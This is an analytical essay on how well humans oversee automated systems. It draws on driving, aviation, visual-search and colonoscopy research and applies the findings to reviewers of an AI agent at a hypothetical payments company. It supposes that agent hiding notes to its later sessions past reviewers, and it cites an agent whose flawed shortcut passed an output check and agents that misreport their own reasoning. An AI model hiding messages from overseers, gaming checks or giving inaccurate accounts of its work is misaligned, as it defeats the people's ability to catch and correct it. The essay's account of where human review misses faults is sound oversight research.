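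In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers took over faster when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, when the alert used sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any level of traffic.

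Liang and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that drivers given more warning before a takeover usually respond more slowly but drive better afterwards. Very short warnings produce quick reactions and poor control. Beyond a certain point, extra warning adds little safety, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. A fast response is therefore not necessarily a good one, since an operator who halts an agent within three seconds of an alert may not have checked whether she is stopping the right job.

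For safety, the slowest drivers' takeover times matter more than the average. Suppose 95 of 100 drivers take over in 2 seconds and the other five take 12, for an average of 2.5 seconds. If drivers have 7 seconds to take over, five run out of time. A new alert that brought the 95 down to 1.5 seconds would cut the average to about 2.0, but the same five would still run out of time. An alert that instead brought the slow five down to 6 seconds would cut the average only to 2.2, but every driver would take over in time.

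Liang and colleagues note that real takeover times are typically skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. With an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, a bell curve puts about one takeover in 2,300 beyond eight seconds, while a lognormal curve, a standard skewed shape, puts about one in 100 there. A designer who knew only the average and standard deviation and assumed a bell curve would underestimate the share of takeovers that take longer than eight seconds by a factor of more than 20.

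An AI company faces the same problem if an operator has to halt an agent before it sends a batch of payments. The company needs to know how often she would be too late, and it can't learn that from a handful of drills. If she would miss the deadline one time in 100, there is an 82 percent chance that she would meet it in all 20 of 20 drills.

Takeover times also exclude the time before anyone asks for help. Most studies use an explicit request, but *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers of ordinary partly automated cars often step in without one. The agent's notes at the payments company don't trigger a request either. If the agent writes a note on Tuesday and a reviewer spots it on Friday, a response time measured from when she raises the alarm omits those three days.

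### How far the results carry over to AI

The experiments with pilots had 16 to 20 participants each. When six of 20 surprised pilots push the nose down first, the true share among similar pilots could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. Chance can make such a result too high or too low, but researchers and journals also tend to favour striking results, which would make the published effect of surprise somewhat too large.

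The participants were volunteers who knew they were in a simulator, so they expected something to happen. They were probably more alert than an operator on an ordinary afternoon, so their results would make the error rate for an AI incident look too low. Real danger could add to the difference, since Landman and colleagues caution that severe stress might impair performance further. Other features of the experiments would make the error rate look too high. Landman and colleagues deliberately misled and distracted their pilots, and the pilots in the 2014 study had no automatic warnings and worked with a colleague who would not advise them. An operator with working alarms and a helpful colleague should do better.

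Probably the most serious limitation of these experiments is that most of the failures were unexpected only in their timing. A stall has a known recovery, and the pilots had practised it. Once they gave up the wrong explanation for what was happening, they had a familiar one to replace it. A responder who finds an AI agent leaving instructions for its later sessions may have neither a familiar explanation nor a procedure to follow. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US aviation regulator, expect the surprises that trained procedures do not cover to become rarer and more individual as automation improves. The error rates from these experiments therefore probably understate how often people would misdiagnose a novel AI incident. They are a closer guide to errors in shutting the system down,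 if the company has a shutdown procedure and its staff have practised it.

Airlines also select their pilots carefully, retrain them regularly and monitor them. Few people who supervise AI agents have comparable preparation, which is another reason to expect them to make more errors than the pilots.

The main reason to expect fewer errors from people responding to AI failures is that the pilots had only seconds to act. Bainbridge noted that people solve problems better with more time, so the cockpit results could greatly exaggerate the errors a responder would make in a slow investigation. The results apply more directly to an operator whose agent is about to send payments.

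## How well reviewers find rare errors: experiments and usage records

The reviewer at the payments company has to find the one bad change among hundreds of good ones, and unlike most of the drivers in the takeover experiments, she gets no signal that something is wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of task mostly with images, such as X-rays of luggage. They have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

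### Skill and threshold

A reviewer's decision is a hit if she flags a faulty change, a miss if she approves one, a false alarm if she flags a sound change, and a correct rejection if she approves one.

A reviewer can miss many faults because she cannot tell faulty changes from sound ones, or because she can but rarely raises an alarm. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each change arouses some amount of suspicion, and that she flags the change if her suspicion passes a threshold, which researchers call the criterion. Faulty changes arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. (The d in the retention studies was a change in performance over time.) Researchers calculate it from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

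d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who catches 84 percent of faults and flags 16 percent of sound changes has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

Suppose she wants to make as few errors as possible and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. She should then flag a change only when it is more likely to be faulty than sound. If suspicion averages 0 for sound changes and d′ for faulty ones, and p is the share of changes that are faulty, her best threshold is

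d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.

If the reviewer has a d′ of 2 and half the changes are faulty, her threshold is 1 and she catches 84 percent of the faults. If 1 percent are faulty, her threshold rises to 3.3 and she catches about 10 percent, although her skill is the same. At that threshold she flags only one sound change in about 2,000. If one change in 50,000 were faulty, she would catch practically none of the faults.

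This is the right policy for the goal she was given. Among 10,000 changes with 100 faults, she makes about 95 errors, nearly all of them misses. With the old threshold, she would catch 84 of the faults but wrongly flag about 1,570 sound changes. The goal itself is flawed, because letting a dangerous change through usually costs the company far more than a false alarm. If she treated a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, her best threshold would return to 1, and the company would have to pay to investigate those 1,570 false alarms.

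### Misses when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, first reported that people searching without a time limit miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when one image in 100 did. When Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with realistic X-ray images of baggage, people missed 20 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 46 percent when one image in 50 did.

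Specialists also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare in their everyday work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognising a test image. Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in one session, knowing they were in a study. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, compared with 30 percent when the same images were read in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

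The two settings differed in stakes as well as in the number of cancers, since nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory session. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20 percent against 27), as expected with a higher threshold, but that difference could be due to chance. Treating each setting as a single reader gives a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so a change in threshold may not explain all the extra misses.

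The radiologists still caught 70 percent of cancers at a prevalence of 1 percent, compared with 10 percent in the worked example. They presumably regarded a missed cancer as much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. The worked example therefore shows the direction of rarity's effect on reviewers, but it poorly predicts how large the effect will be for a conscientious one.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained security officers also miss rare targets. As Hopkin describes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched several sets of bags with few banned objects and one set with many. They did better on the set with many, and the improvement lasted when banned objects became rare again.

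How often each kind of target appears also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer who catches ordinary bugs every day could therefore miss the agent's notes to its later sessions. The players had little at stake, though, and some may never have learned what the rarest items looked like, in which case they missed them through lack of skill rather than a change of threshold.

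In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1 to 30 percent and one of about half. Rare targets shifted people's thresholds towards "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations but did not reliably change their sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The average shift may be too large, because smaller studies reported bigger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions used rates of 2 to 5 percent, at least a thousand times the one-in-50,000 failure rate at the payments company.

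People shifted their thresholds about one standard deviation further when they learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they could tell from a long run of correct rejections that targets were rare. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the opposite way, broadening a category's definition and putting more cases into it as it became rarer. The payments reviewer seldom finds out whether an approval was right, so the laboratory average may exaggerate her shift. But screening radiologists rarely get immediate feedback either, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic.

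### Attempts to reduce the misses

A person can miss a rare target by ending the search before reaching it, or by looking straight at it and judging it harmless. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Making people search longer has mostly failed to reduce misses.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists past attempts to reduce the effect. Researchers have shown people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, forced them to wait before answering, and split images in half. The effect persisted each time. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Pairs of searchers did better in some experiments but not in others. Asking people to pick the most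 target-like item in every image eliminated the effect, but it also meant they picked an item in every harmless image. When researchers then asked whether the item was a real target, the effect came back. A rule that the payments reviewer must spend at least a minute on each change resembles the forced wait, so the company should not expect it to help much.

Motivation makes some difference. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people's own interest in the task helped, as did false feedback about their performance. An employer would have difficulty using false feedback for long, because reviewers who discovered the deception might stop believing any feedback.

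The most promising remedy is to show people more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried. Only one, a burst of images with frequent targets and feedback, helped people detect rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among 11 Ls. In the ordinary trials, one display in ten contained a T and the students got no feedback. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either as a block in the middle of the session or scattered through it. Both arrangements raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

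A second experiment used two targets, T and O. Students improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the added trials. Eye tracking suggested that these trials drew people's attention to items sharing features with the letter they had been seeing, without making them inspect more items. If the payments company seeds its review queue with ordinary bugs, its reviewers will probably find more ordinary bugs, but they may not get better at spotting a note that an agent has left for itself. The company also can't seed a failure that no one has thought of.

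*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

### Long watches and trusted checkers

Watching an agent run is a different task from reviewing a stored change. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between vigilance experiments, in which signals appear briefly and vanish, and screening, in which the image stays until the person moves on. An operator whose attention lapses while a suspicious command scrolls past may never see it, but a reviewer can reread the line.

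Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching therefore applies mainly to the operator, but rarity affects both the operator and whoever reads the log later. Caruso and colleagues cite early vigilance experiments by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which rarer signals changed people's thresholds for reporting a signal but not their sensitivity. An operator on a long watch could thus miss the command because her attention has drifted, because she has come to expect nothing, or both. Keeping the log for later reading would help with drifting attention but not with low expectations.

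Automated checkers introduce automation bias, and even experts are prone to it. One reason may be that following a good checker is usually sensible. Suppose 1 percent of changes are faulty, and a checker stops 95 percent of those while passing every sound change. About one in 2,000 of the changes it passes is then faulty. If the payments reviewer kept her d′ of 2 on those changes and still aimed for the fewest errors overall, she would catch about 0.3 percent of the remaining faults, which are the only ones she is there to catch.

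The same arithmetic explains why an agent's supervisor can become less likely to catch a fault as the agent improves. The table assumes that d′ is 2, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that there are 100,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Share of faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 10% | 46% | 5,400 | 1,600 |
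| 1% | 10% | 900 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 99 | fewer than 1 |

The company is still right to want the better agent, because fewer faults get through in total. But when the agent's fault rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, missed faults fall only to a sixth of their earlier number. A manager who assumed that the reviewer would still catch 46 percent of faults would expect 540 missed faults and get 900. At a fault rate of 0.1 percent, the company would be almost as safe without the reviewer.

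The calculation holds sensitivity constant, which is probably too generous. Testing tends to remove the obvious faults first, so the remaining ones may be harder to recognise, and the reviewer will have seen fewer examples. Passi and Singh (2026) also argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent, but they did not measure this effect.

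### How people check AI work in practice

Looking for a letter T is very different from reading code or an agent's log. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, observe that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, so it shows little about what people do at work. Interviews and fieldwork fill part of that gap, but they cannot measure how often reviewers miss errors.

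The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real checking job. Four groups of three people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on areas where they had learned the AI was weak. This saves effort when the AI fails in familiar ways, but it directs attention away from areas where nobody has yet seen it fail. Faas and colleagues were studying what reviewers need from an interface, so the workshops are evidence about how people approach checking rather than how many errors they catch.

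In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at least weekly. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing on a plan with it and dividing the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. They did most of their checking after the agent finished, and had four ways of shortening it.

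The developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, file lists and explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and judging that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

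At the payments company, a reviewer who took any of the first three shortcuts would probably let the agent's note through. The plan may not mention it, the tests pass, and the list of changed files looks normal at a glance. A reviewer who relies on the tests is no better at detecting a fault than the tests are, however skilled she is at reading code.

How carefully participants checked also depended on the task. One developer said he read and approved every line of code for serious systems, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several had to review the whole result again after each correction they requested, because the agent might have changed other things. The study had only 17 participants, 12 of whom worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. Participants were also experienced users with mostly short tasks, so people with less experience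 or longer-running agents may well check less thoroughly.

These habits conflict with what some researchers recommend. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people must assess agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably reveal errors and nobody can list every failure in advance. Passi and Singh describe an output check that failed in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging the results for each fly and then for the group. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The team discovered the error only when they examined how the agent had reached the answer.

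Examining the steps can take far longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh describe another test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take a reviewer half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

For a different task, tracking a walking fly's legs, one of the biologists had a method that took less work. He plotted the left and right legs together. They should move alternately, so a plot without that pattern would mean that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot would look normal if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when moving data between two programming languages that number items differently. A reviewer who relies on this kind of check can be very likely to catch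 one fault but also very likely to miss another.

AI explanations have had mixed effects. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty in words, and work by Shang and colleagues in which explanations of what would have changed the AI's answer improved decisions. They also cite a warning from Schuff and colleagues that superficial features can lead users to misread explanations. An agent's account of its own reasoning is a particularly weak basis for approval. Passi and Singh report that such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. One developer estimated that his agent was wrong about its reasons 10 percent of the time but still sounded confident.

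### Why an approval rate reveals little

Software can record how often people approve an agent's actions, interrupt it or let it run without asking for approval. A 99 percent approval rate does not show that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is good.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes are faulty. One reviewer rejects exactly those 100, while another rejects 100 at random and catches, on average, one fault. Both approve 99 percent of the changes. When faults are this rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how reviewers treat sound changes, so the company can't use it to judge how well they catch faulty ones.

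Averages also mix different kinds of work. If a developer reads every line of the payment code but lets an agent run freely on a prototype, his overall approval rate describes neither habit. Interruptions are also ambiguous, because a developer may stop an agent after noticing something dangerous or to add a detail he forgot. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed routinely stopped the agent and started again with a better prompt, because correcting it midway did not work.

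To find out whether review works, the company has to know which changes were faulty and count how many of them its reviewers approved. Real faults that come to light later are a biased sample because they exclude those that nobody notices. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert cases with known answers, as their experiment did, to measure how many cancers radiologists miss. A payments company could do the same with faulty changes, provided it keeps any that reviewers approve out of the live system. It would take time to plant enough faults for a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches seven of ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

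## Whether routine use of AI weakens unaided performance: field and learning studies

A reviewer at a payments company who catches seven of ten planted faults this year may have caught nine of ten before the company bought its automated checker. The company can find out only if it tested her before the purchase, which few employers would think to do. Clinics can detect such a decline more easily, because they routinely record what their doctors find and some doctors work with an AI aid one day and without it the next.

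### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The centres belonged to a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from roughly the three months before the AI arrived. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each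 centre after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4 percent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), although the data are consistent with a change of up to half in either direction.

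The detection rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. The later rates in this table are calculated from the counts that Budzyń and colleagues published.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, unaided | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
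| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at centres 1 and 3, where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain the larger falls at these two centres, but it would lower the overall average only if the doctors' rates had been unusually high that autumn. A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and the 14 men's from 25.2 to 22.4 percent.

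### What else could have lowered the rate

The detection rate is calculated over all patients, including those without adenomas, so it falls if healthier patients come in. After AI was introduced, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the rate slightly, but more of them were men, which should have raised it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before.

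Age alone could not explain the six-point fall in adenoma detection. Doctors found adenomas in 14.8 percent of patients under 60 and 35.6 percent of older ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points. The median age changed by three years, which suggests a much smaller shift. But the researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred, and the two groups could have differed in unrecorded ways.

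Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier and more tired doctors might have found less. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase as a limitation and attribute it mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients partly replaced people who would have come for screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of examinations in the study.

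There is also some indirect evidence against tiredness as an explanation. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 39.4 percent of the first three examinations of the day and 40.9 percent of later ones. With AI, the rate fell from 49.9 to 39.9 percent. Unaided detection therefore did not fall during the working day, although a busy winter may tire doctors more than a single day does.

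All four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison centres without it, so anything else that changed in Polish clinics that winter would look like an effect of AI. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the study period short and that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. But if so, AI is also less likely to have eroded their skill in that time. Osmani also doubted that it had, and wondered whether the doctors had changed their habits instead.

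A change of habit fits the facts better than skill decay. The losses in the retention studies came from people who had little or no practice, whereas these doctors did 47 percent of their later examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. Both experiments concern how people search during a task, which can change without any loss of ability.

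van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable version of the same idea. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may put their attention elsewhere, for example into exposing more of the bowel wall. The letter calls this skill reallocation and considers it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

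The examinations with the AI switched on make the findings harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, compared with 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 points, so a rate of about 36 percent would have been expected if nothing else had changed. Something may have lowered detection both with and without the AI. The cause could be different patients or busier clinics. It could also be that doctors had become less thorough, which would lower detection even with the AI on because it can only mark growths that the doctor brings into view.

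If AI does weaken unaided work, it also distorts trials of its benefit by lowering the unaided baseline. In the period after AI was introduced, detection was 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it, but part of that gap could reflect weaker unaided work. The payments company could likewise overstate the checker's benefit if it compared its reviewers with and without the checker a year after buying it and credited the checker with the whole difference.

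The researchers have become more cautious about their result. When the study appeared, they told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a later reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, they described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later results from colonoscopy

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a finding doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory.

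The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Three did worse at the end than at the start, and three did better. The confidence interval for the change puts the final rate anywhere from about 23 to about 31 percent, so the study could have missed a modest loss.

The two studies conflict less directly than they seem to. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, like a change of habit, and disappear once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, since their detection did not improve with it. Some may have disliked using it.

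A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no loss of unaided skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that it covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations continued to improve at unaided detection, while the others showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats it as robust evidence against a loss of skill but acknowledges that it took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and such improvement could hide a loss caused by AI.

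Evidence from other areas of medicine is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. The colonoscopy studies make it plausible that unaided detection drops temporarily during routine AI use, but they give little support to the idea that experienced doctors permanently lose the skill within a few months.

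### Pilots who have flown by hand recently

Gan and Gan summarise two studies of whether airline pilots who have practised recently perform better. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to their recent flying experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, following an exact path down to the runway. Recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did.

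An airline could use this result to decide which pilots to retrain first. The result also suggests that a long career does not make up for a lack of recent practice. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's study as a case in which automation has diminished pilots' skills. The correlation in that study cannot establish this, because skilled pilots may choose to fly by hand more often.

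Pilots who often fly by hand can outperform those who don't even if practice has no effect. Suppose 50 of 100 pilots are good at manual flying and score 80, the other 50 score 60, and practice changes no one's score. If 40 of the good pilots and 10 of the others often fly by hand, those who do will average 76 and those who don't will average 64, and the 12-point gap would look like a benefit of practice. Pilots who fly different routes or aircraft may differ in age and training as well as in how often they land. Selecting the 126 pilots at random makes them more representative of their airlines, but it does not randomly assign how much they practise.

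The retention studies measured the same people before and after a gap, which makes it likely that practice accounts for some of the correlation. An airline could find out how much by randomly assigning extra manual flying to some of its pilots and testing all of them a year later. Without such a trial, researchers cannot use the correlation to estimate how fast pilots lose skill or how much practice would prevent the loss.

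### Learning a skill with AI help

Experienced endoscopists and pilots learned their skills before the automation arrived, but a new reviewer at the payments company may never have worked without it. If she fails an unaided test, she may need to learn the skill for the first time rather than relearn it. Gan and Gan warn that a person can perform better with a tool while learning less from the work, and that a test taken with the tool cannot reveal this.

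Results from the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when it began, show why the later test matters. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after it was removed. The last figure was pushed up because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in that phase. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the researchers found essentially no change from the first phase to the last (odds ratio 1.03). The AI therefore improved the doctors' results without any clear effect on their own skill. However, the patients were older in the last phase, which the comparison did not adjust for, and this could have hidden a loss of skill. So could the improvement the doctors would normally have made over the two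 years or so that the study took.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning directly, in an experiment on people who were new to a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Gan and Gan, the experiment provides evidence that AI assistance can affect learning, and the results varied with how people used the AI. How trainees use AI may therefore matter more than whether their company allows it during training. A trainee who asks the AI to explain why a piece of code fails has to think about the code, while one who pastes in the AI's correction may not. Gan and Gan point out that the experiment concerns how people form a skill, so it gives no estimate of how fast an experienced programmer would lose one.

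AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 examinations that each did alone and without AI. All six had already done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies.

The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of their patients and the others in 30.3 percent. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook (12.5 percent against 7.1). They seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though many of the times were missing from the records. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to look more carefully. The comparison is less reliable than one would expect with 6,000 patients, because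 only three doctors had trained each way and nobody had assigned them at random. One unusually careful doctor could have produced much of the difference.

These doctors learned under supervision and still had to examine the bowel themselves, while the AI pointed out what they had missed. The payments reviewer seldom gets immediate feedback like this. A checker that marked suspicious code after she gave her own verdict might teach her in the same way, though only about faults it can detect.

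### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that the way companies now build and use AI agents damages the abilities that oversight depends on. In their account, an agent produces plans and results faster than its user can review them and keeps asking for permission to continue, so the user develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying close attention to what she approves. She has fewer occasions to look for evidence or question a result, and her critical judgement and knowledge of the task deteriorate as a result. Developers may then train new agents on her approvals, which would favour agents whose plans are easy to skim.

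The first part of this account agrees with the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers rarely watched their agents work and took shortcuts when checking the results. But people can take shortcuts without losing any ability. A developer who skims a summary might still find the fault if he read the code instead.

The claim that judgement deteriorates has weaker support. The Polish study is consistent with it, but the Norwegian study and the one by Okumura and colleagues found no lasting loss. All three tested whether doctors could spot growths on a screen, a much narrower ability than judging an agent's plan. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain activity during assisted writing does not show how well they would later judge an agent's work unaided.

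Researchers could blame current design only after comparing people who use differently designed agents. The colonoscopy studies compared AI with no AI. Shen and Tamkin's experiment comes closer because its results depended on how people used the AI. But if participants chose how to use it, those who used it thoughtfully may already have been better learners. Mitchell and colleagues present a potential feedback loop in which poor approvals make later agents harder to oversee, but this is a prediction.

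The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it does not show that people's abilities decline over time.

Another objection is that AI frees time people could spend on practice or harder cases, but that depends on how the employer uses the time. When screening was suspended, the Polish clinics used their spare capacity to see patients from the waiting list. A payments company might well give its reviewers more changes to approve, which would leave them less time to examine each one.

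Mitchell and colleagues are most persuasive about new staff, who may not get the practice that others learned from. Their claim that people who already have the skills will lose them is plausible, but the evidence is too mixed to show how much they would lose or how soon.

### Following reviewers and responders over time

None of these studies measured how reviewers' or incident responders' ability to handle AI failures changes over months or years. Gan and Gan conclude that existing evidence does not establish whether a change in practice alters people's later unaided detection, or how long they would need to rebuild it. They propose a study that would link records of people's work to repeated tests of their performance.

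For reviewers, such a study would be feasible but large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent in the share of planted faults caught, a company would need about 350 faults in each round of testing. With 35 reviewers, that means ten faults each, and more if the reviewers differed widely in skill. The faults would have to be equally hard in every round, and some reviewers would need to keep working without the automated checker so that the company could separate the checker's effect from other changes during the year.

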